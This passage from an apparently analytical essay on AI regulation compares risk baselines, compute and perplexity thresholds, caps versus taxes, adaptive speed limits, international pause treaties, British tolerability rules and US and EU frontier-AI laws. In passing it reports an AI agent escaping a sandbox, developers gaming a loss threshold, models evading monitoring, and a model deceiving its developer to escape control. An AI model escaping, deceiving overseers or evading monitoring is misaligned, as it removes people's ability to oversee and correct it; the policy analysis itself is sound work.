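Two companies can also each pass the test because the other's model is available. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year if either of two similar models is available, and 0.1% if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk while the other is available, yet withdrawing both would cut the risk by 90%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

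A fixed baseline also has a drawback. After a dangerous open-weight model is released, a regulator who still compares new models with the world before that release would refuse ones that add no further danger. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that can't control its rivals. But a government has much less excuse for ignoring the combined risk of all releases in its territory, because it can control every company there.

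The choice of baseline can also hide danger in a single product. For safety-critical systems, Khlaaf and West reject the proposal to accept an AI system if it performs at least as well as the average person doing the same job, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

### Training compute and why it ages

A regulator who distrusts capability tests can instead set a threshold based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Models above that threshold are subject to extra duties but are not banned. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher.

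Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it just over the European line. A company can do this sum before it starts training, long before anyone could test the finished model. Compute is therefore a cheap way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

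A compute threshold goes out of date because training methods improve. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the operations each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 10^24 in two years and will fall below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies will cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Lowering it would cover the more efficient models, but it would also cover more models that are behind the frontier.

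The link between operations and ability also depends on the kind of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and is rewarded for good results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that progress in scaling up pretraining slowed after GPT-4 and companies turned to reinforcement learning, which dramatically improved reasoning. A rule based on the size of a training run works best when size is the main source of progress, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift could make regulation more diffuse and complex.

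Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the threshold. This is good advice, though it makes the limit less predictable for companies, and a government under pressure could use that power to loosen the limit.

The AI Futures Project would limit what companies do with their computing power instead of how much they use in one training run. In its main example, a developer must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share for ordinary research would have to publish the results, where competitors could use them. Another option would let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training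 at least nine months earlier.

These rules are easier to check than a probability, and harder for a government to turn against one company because they apply to every company equally. But they are also blunt, as the group finds that a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time early in a takeoff, when models are still fairly weak, though time would be most valuable near the end.

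### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

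where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance scores 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% scores 0.69.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for his proposal, because a capability threshold covers only the abilities that someone thought to test, while perplexity might show that a model has become more capable in ways nobody has looked for.

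Altman and Brockman adopted the idea eight days later, in their post on limits to superintelligence. Their two principles are that superintelligence should have "evolving limits" on how smart it becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. According to Constantin, the post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but doesn't explain what would happen to a company that ignored it.

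A limit of this kind is a conditional hard constraint. A company may cross it only with evidence of adequate safeguards, however much profit or medical progress is at stake. How strict the limit is depends on who judges the evidence. If each company judges its own, the limit is close to the self-imposed frameworks that companies have already revised. OpenAI does claim to have accepted a delay for the sake of caution once, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox.

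The pace of recent progress makes the level of the limit important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would reach a limit 0.1 below the current level in under eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

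### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The measure does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set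 just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of the progress of those years.

Developers could also game a threshold based on a model's loss. They could change how they train the model so that its loss is worse but the model is no weaker, and Kaplan thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Most safety limits are less vulnerable to this. A factory can falsify a benzene reading, but it can't easily make an accurate instrument show less benzene without releasing less.

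Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make each new model more dangerous while appearing to hold progress back. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports, from Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the time before the limit rises to find better ways of training.

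Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same page, and the logarithms add up to −1,300 for each. If one model divides the page into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.67, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would solve this. Agreeing on a text is harder, because OpenAI used its own unpublished code, which other companies can't test their models on, and once a text is public, developers can train on it.

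These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, which neither Pachocki nor OpenAI proposed. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. If passing any one of the limits stopped a company, a developer that disguised its loss would still have to disguise the other measures. But each extra measure makes it more likely that a harmless model is stopped, and someone still has to set each limit. Neither company has suggested a number for any of them.

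## When cost-benefit reasoning itself recommends a fixed limit

Even someone who cares only about total welfare can have reason to support a fixed limit on AI models. Such a limit may block a model whose benefits exceed its risks, which makes the world worse off. But judging each model on its merits avoids that loss only if somebody can work out the benefits and risks correctly and will act on the answer. When officials lack information or face constant pressure to approve, a limit that nobody reopens for each case can produce more welfare than case-by-case judgment.

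### Why a cap can beat a tax

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity instead of capping it. With perfect information, a regulator could get the same result either way, by ordering the ideal amount of pollution control or by setting the tax that leads companies to choose it. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that the two differ when the regulator doesn't know exactly what pollution control will cost. A tax leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a cap fixes that amount and leaves the cost uncertain. The difference in expected welfare is

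advantage of the tax = *σ*² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*².

Here *c* is how fast the cost of removing one more tonne rises as companies remove more, *b* is how fast the benefit of removing one more tonne falls, and *σ*² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The tax is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the cap is better if *b* is larger.

Suppose a regulator estimates that a factory should keep 100 tonnes of waste out of a river, the point at which removing another tonne would cost $1,000 and do $1,000 of good. Each further tonne costs $10 more to remove than the one before. The factory's costs are equally likely to turn out $200 a tonne higher or lower than expected. If the regulator taxes waste at $1,000 a tonne, the factory removes 80 tonnes when costs are high and 120 when they are low. If a cap instead requires it to remove 100 tonnes, it removes 100 whatever its costs.

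| Benefit of removing one more tonne | Ideal removal, with high or low costs | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $40 with each tonne | 96 or 104 tonnes | $6,400 | $400 |
| Falls by $2 with each tonne | 83 or 117 tonnes | $67 | $1,667 |

In the first row, the river might become unfit for swimming if the factory removes slightly too little pollution, so hitting the target matters more than saving money. In the second row, every tonne of pollution does about the same harm, so the factory should remove less when removal is expensive.

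Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reports that research on carbon dioxide strongly favours a tax. Five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the total in the atmosphere, so one more tonne does almost the same damage however much companies emit in that time. Fraud and faulty code from AI are probably similar, because the thousandth case does about as much harm as the first.

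Loss of control might belong in the first row if the danger rises sharply once models pass a certain level of capability, but only if the regulator knows roughly where that level is. Suppose a $1 trillion loss will occur when models reach some point between 100 and 200 on a scale of capability, and every point is equally likely. Each extra point in that range then adds $10 billion to the expected loss. Because the expected harm rises steadily, even though the actual harm arrives suddenly, Weitzman's formula would favour a charge of $10 billion per point rather than a cap.

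The case for a cap is stronger if precautions cost most when they are most needed. A company that pays a charge for risk will take fewer precautions when they are expensive, and Weitzman shows that this counts against the charge if precautions are also unusually beneficial then. Their costs and benefits seem likely to rise together in frontier AI, since a model that hides its goals would be both harder to make safe and more dangerous.

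Caps can also be easier to enforce. Weitzman notes that inspectors can sometimes check cheaply whether a company has met a target even when its exact output is difficult to measure. A regulator can check whether a developer has installed a required safeguard, but it would struggle to calculate a tax based on each model's expected harm.

### Rules, standards and repeated pressure

A regulator could avoid both taxes and caps by judging each release separately. Lawyers call this applying a standard, such as "drive safely", instead of a rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour". A standard can fit each case better, but only if the people who apply it judge well.

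Suppose 100 models come up for release and 10 of them are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $200 billion, and blocking a safe one costs $10 billion. A capability limit that blocked all 10 dangerous models and 30 safe ones would cost $300 billion. Reviewers who approved one in five dangerous models and rejected one in twenty safe ones would make mistakes costing $445 billion. If they still rejected one in twenty safe models, they would do better than the limit only if they approved fewer than about one in eight dangerous ones.

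Companies can also reapply after a rejection. If a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing each independent review, and its developer submits it three times with small changes, the chance that it passes at least once is 49%.

Reviewers are also likely to err more often in the developer's favor than against it. The developer supplies much of the evidence and has an incentive to believe its model is safe, as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds. It also has a lot of money at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale will press its case hard at every review.

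Companies lobby over rules too, but they must do so before they know which of their models a rule will block. Weitzman suggests that if an agency can adjust a price while only the legislature can change a quantity, the agency's flexibility may expose it more to special interests. A rule still needs political support, as Congress showed when it suspended the ban on saccharin. Established companies may also welcome a strict rule because it keeps out competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that critics of government intervention to slow AI have raised this worry.

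### A cap that follows the evidence

Even if officials never made mistakes or gave in to lobbying, the company might know more than they do and care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, under certain conditions, the best response is the adjustable cap they propose for technologies that nobody can scale back.

Suppose a new technology has a 30% chance of bringing society $10 billion in benefits and a 70% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. Society's expected loss is $4 billion. But a company that receives the whole gain and bears only a fifth of the harm expects to make $1.6 billion, so it would go ahead.

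The regulator can choose from a wide range of taxes, subsidies and limits, but it doesn't know what the company has learned or how much of the harm the company bears. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each scheme by its worst expected result for society across these possibilities. By this measure, no scheme does better than an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go further and charges nothing below the limit.

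If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat the regulator's own best plan. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Because it is keener to expand than society is, it will do so only when society would also want it to. On average, then, the limit does no worse than the regulator's own plan.

Some other schemes offer the same guarantee at the start. But if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only scheme that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects a regulator to relent may push ahead to force a change.

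The proof assumes that a good technology gets better as it expands and a bad one gets worse. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and that the company is never more cautious than society and knows at least as much as the regulator. An AI developer that doesn't look for dangers, however, could easily know less than an outside evaluator. The model has only one company, so no rival can overtake it.

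The "worst case" concerns what the company knows and wants, not the worst that the technology could do. The regulator still sets the limit by weighing expected benefits against expected harms, and will set it too high if it underestimates the danger. Reassuring evidence lets the limit rise faster, while something like the break-in at Hugging Face should slow or stop the rise. But a company can't cross the current limit by paying, or by arguing that its own model deserves an exception.

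Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence against the letter, since a society that ignores a 10% risk will usually escape harm.

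### When a risk ceiling and a deadline conflict

Time is more valuable if researchers can use it to make a technology safer as well as to learn how dangerous it is. How much time they need depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government that promises both a low risk and a short delay may be unable to keep both promises.

The scenario is the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds a ceiling on the total hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, which is close to the group's example of 1%. Each new level of capability must also arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so development can last at most 30 months.

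The minimum time needed to meet the ceiling follows in four steps:

- Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.
- Safety research has to reduce this rate by a factor of 2.82 ÷ 0.0492, or about 57. That takes about 5.84 halvings, since 2^5.84 is about 57.
- If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.94 months.
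- The total is 5.84 × 2.94, or about 17.2 months.

This fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34.4 months, and no policy can keep both promises. Productivity must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57%, of the assumed value. The real minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no computing power for developing the model.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The developer spends the first year on safety research alone. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five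 years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, though, and few companies could survive that long without outside money.

These figures depend on assumptions. The AI Futures Project chose the 75%, the 18 months and the rival's year. Gan then set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the calculation is better evidence that the two promises can conflict than that a regulator could achieve 8%.

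The ceiling also does not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard rate at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a total risk of 1 − *e*^(−1.476), or 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under Gan's policy is only 8% because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Weitzman's choice between two kinds of uncertainty arises here too. A risk ceiling fixes the danger but lets the delay vary. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research works as well as assumed, 25 months if it works half as well, and 52 months if it works a quarter as well. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power instead fixes the delay and lets the danger vary. A government that fears a rival may care more about knowing the delay than knowing the danger.

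### When a national limit shifts the risk abroad

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and refuses to slow down. If we ignore the rival, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk posed by its own AI from 75% to 65%. With the rival included, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival uses that time to build similar systems with less safety research.

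| Leader's policy while the rival races | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The middle column applies only if the first country to finish can protect everyone, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other country's. If it can't, even the best national limit in the table leaves an 86% risk. These numbers come from the same assumed scenario, but they show why a regulator who looks only at domestic companies could choose a limit that makes the world less safe.

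If both countries pause, neither gains an advantage over the other, but each could still benefit from cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, both countries race and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

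That chance becomes harder to maintain as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, which leaves inspectors less time to find it. With Gan's illustrative monitoring costs, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If those costs are halved, it remains worthwhile for 31.8 months.

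Rivals may also restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that care only about profit, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can't race forever, because a disaster would end their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, both may keep racing or both may hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A public limit could be especially useful in this middle range, because it would give each company a reason to expect restraint from the other. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

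### The proposed treaty on training compute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty meant to stop risk from moving abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, and would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

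The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without involving anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might sanction those that refused to join.

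Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This would make it harder for a country to divert its growing supply of chips to a secret programme, which is the main weakness of the pause in Gan's model. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could produce dangerous models below the compute limit. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to check than the rules on chips. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites after a 1987 agreement, but forbidden experiments on a computer are harder to recognise than missiles.

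The treaty is a hard limit, but the argument for it is largely about consequences. Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing towards superintelligence would be worse, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% might weigh the same drawbacks and reject the treaty.

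### The cost of a badly placed limit

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low threshold because they think one set too high would do far more damage. But setting a limit too high or too low can cause large losses. In the steep case of the river example, the cap's average loss was $400. If the regulator misjudges the benefits and requires the factory to remove 120 tonnes instead of 100, the average loss rises to $10,400. A tax based on the same misjudgement would raise it to $16,400, so the mistake is a reason to make limits easier to correct, not to prefer taxes.

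A fixed limit on AI could also block work that would make AI safer. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. If governments had turned that into a permanent cap, safety researchers could not have used the more powerful models that followed. According to Gan, Amodei believes safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones.

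Slowing capability research can even increase the danger. When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model before the next one and the extra time brings no added protection.

Mistakes matter less if regulators can correct them quickly. Weitzman points out that the choice between a price and a quantity would hardly matter if planners could adjust either one continually. In practice they have to keep their choice until the next revision, which can take years. A treaty may be even harder to change, since either leading power could refuse. Scher and colleagues would therefore require only a small number of governments to agree to a change.

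But making a limit easy to revise also encourages companies to lobby against it. A company with a finished model just above the limit has a strong reason to call the limit outdated, and sometimes it will be right. Regulators could reduce the pressure by reviewing the limit on preset dates, relying on published evidence, and applying any change to every company at once. They would also need the power to tighten the limit immediately after a serious incident, when waiting for the next review could be disastrous.

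## Mixed rules: a fixed limit with balancing below it

A regulator can also combine a fixed limit with case-by-case balancing. British safety regulators have done this since the late 1980s, first for nuclear power and then for other dangerous industries. They treat some risks as too high to allow and others as too low to pursue. For risks in between, they require companies to weigh safety against cost, giving safety extra weight.

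### The British tolerability framework

The framework came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1987 the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so the next year in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

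The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the upper limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, who are paid and trained. Below one in a million a year, HSE calls a risk "broadly acceptable" and doesn't usually ask for further reductions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees nuclear sites, uses the same limit for the public and the same lower threshold for the risk that accidents at a site pose to any person outside it. For the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people, its figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

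Between the two levels, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Part of an underground road in a Welsh colliery collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued. The law required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of underground roads unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board had left the stretch that collapsed unsupported, and argued that it couldn't be expected to prop up every road in every mine.

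The Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. An owner therefore still has to install a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth. The owner also carries the burden of proof, and Parliament kept that rule when it made reasonable practicability the general standard for workplaces in 1974. The European Commission later sued Britain for not making employers' duties absolute, but lost in 2007.

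No statute specifies how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross". At the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that costs could reach about twice the benefits when the risk to the public is low, and about ten times the benefits when the risk is close to the upper limit.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that will run for another 40 years, and a safeguard would halve their risk of death. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. Without discounting, the sums are:

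| Each neighbour's yearly risk now | Deaths avoided in 40 years | Value | Most the company must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | £8 million | No maximum: it must get below the limit or close |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | £2 million | £10 million, if the factor is 5 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | £200,000 | £400,000, if the factor is 2 |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.01 | £20,000 | Normally nothing |

If the safeguard costs £6 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it only in the first row, while the British test requires it in the first two. The company can't avoid the requirement by saying it can't afford the safeguard, because HSE doesn't consider a firm's ability to pay. OSHA's feasibility test, by contrast, can excuse an industry that the cost would ruin.

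Inspectors usually start by asking whether the company follows established good practice. They do this arithmetic only when a plant is unusual or a safeguard is very expensive. For AI, checking against good practice could be more useful than the calculation. If one developer already screens its training data for dangerous biology, its competitors would have to do the same or prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate. The reviewers who scored companies' safety frameworks found that most developers could do much better by copying practices their competitors already use.

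### Is the upper limit balancing in disguise?

A sceptic could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that the upper limit is itself an earlier cost-benefit judgement. HSE compared 1 in 10,000 with the chance of dying on the roads, a risk people accept because they want to travel. It described the limit as applying to people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". It also allows an activity to continue above the limit for "exceptional reasons", and admits that the limits rarely constrain industry, since most British industries are already well below them.

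Most of this concerns the reason for the rule, not its form. The form matters to a plant's neighbours because it determines whether the owner can exceed the limit by pointing to large benefits. Suppose ten people live beside a factory and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being killed by it every year. That is 0.1 expected deaths a year, valued at £200,000, or £2 million if safety is weighted by a factor of ten. If the only remedy costs £5 million a year, balancing doesn't require it, even with that weighting. The limit forbids the factory to carry on, because each neighbour's risk is a hundred times too high. Unlike balancing, the limit stops a company from imposing an enormous risk on people just because there are few of them.

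The exception for "exceptional reasons" gives the sceptic a better argument. A limit that officials can lift for a good enough cause depends on their willingness to refuse, and there are many good causes for advancing frontier AI, from curing cancer to staying ahead of China.

Protecting small groups also matters less when a catastrophe would strike people at random across the whole world. In the invented release decision, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people gives each person a 1 in 800,000 chance of death. This is barely above the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, if we treat it as one year's risk. With a factor of two, the company would have to buy the $150 billion safeguard that ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejected, because it costs less than twice the expected loss of $100 billion. If the safeguard cost $250 billion, the company could release the model without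 it.

HSE has a separate test for disasters, which treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented model also passes this test, although it might kill 100 million people, two million times as many. If the permitted chance instead fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100 million deaths would be 1 in 10 billion, and the model would exceed it by a factor of a million. A regulator who applied the British framework to AI would have to choose between these two limits, and British practice with factories and reactors gives little guidance.

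### What AI laws fix and who decides

Under the British framework, the regulator sets the limit, and the company weighs costs against benefits below it and must prove that it weighed them correctly. AI laws and proposals divide these tasks in several other ways.

| Law or proposal | Kind of rule | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Substantive limit, with no number | The developer, then the courts |
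| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure and process | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Disclosure and process, with outside audits from 2028 | The developer |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Process, with a limit that developers set for themselves | The developer, subject to review by the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill in Congress) | Evaluation, with a power to block models | A federal regulator, case by case |
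| MONITOR Act (bill in Congress) | Licence before release | A federal regulator, case by case |
| SAFE AI Act (draft in Congress) | Federal safety standards, possibly with limits on growth | A federal regulator |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Process and audit | The company |

None of them states a maximum probability of catastrophe.

SB 1047 came closest to the *Edwards* test. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and forbidden developers to release any that carried an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A court would presumably have judged whether a risk was unreasonable by comparing the danger with the precautions a careful developer could have taken. But the burden of proof would have been on the state, whereas in *Edwards* it was on the Coal Board.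 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

State legislators then became more cautious. Partly in response to that controversy, later bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

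SB 53, California's second attempt, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, but the law sets no limit on how much risk the developer may accept. A company that promised to stop at a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe and one that promised to stop at 1 in 100 could both comply with the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same three elements in the California, New York and Illinois laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days.

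Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This is an improvement because someone other than the developer will check the developer's conduct. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework has to pass a company that keeps weak commitments.

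Definitions also affect what these laws cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from 2026. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident, while the federal draft has no such condition. If a model helped a hundred separate poisoners kill ten people each, the 1,000 deaths would fall outside the state definition. The federal draft also counts some safety incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet, which matters if the aim is to learn from near misses. Unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

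### The EU's acceptance criteria

Besides prohibiting particular practices, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but it sets no numerical standard for these duties.

The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the danger or its safeguards fail. It may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or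 withdrawing it.

This has more in common with the British framework than any other rule already in force. A developer that exceeds its own limit cannot use large profits as a defence, and it must keep reducing risks that are already below the limit. But the developer sets the limit itself, which is like letting the owner of a nuclear plant choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

The Commission has some control over the choice. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it rejected a few lax criteria and published its reasons, a common European limit might gradually emerge. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and try to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

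### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal proposals would give these decisions to the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its requirements depended on the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, though the Foundation for American Innovation notes that states would have kept most of their authority over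 how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company would learn how much risk was too much only when the regulator blocked a model.

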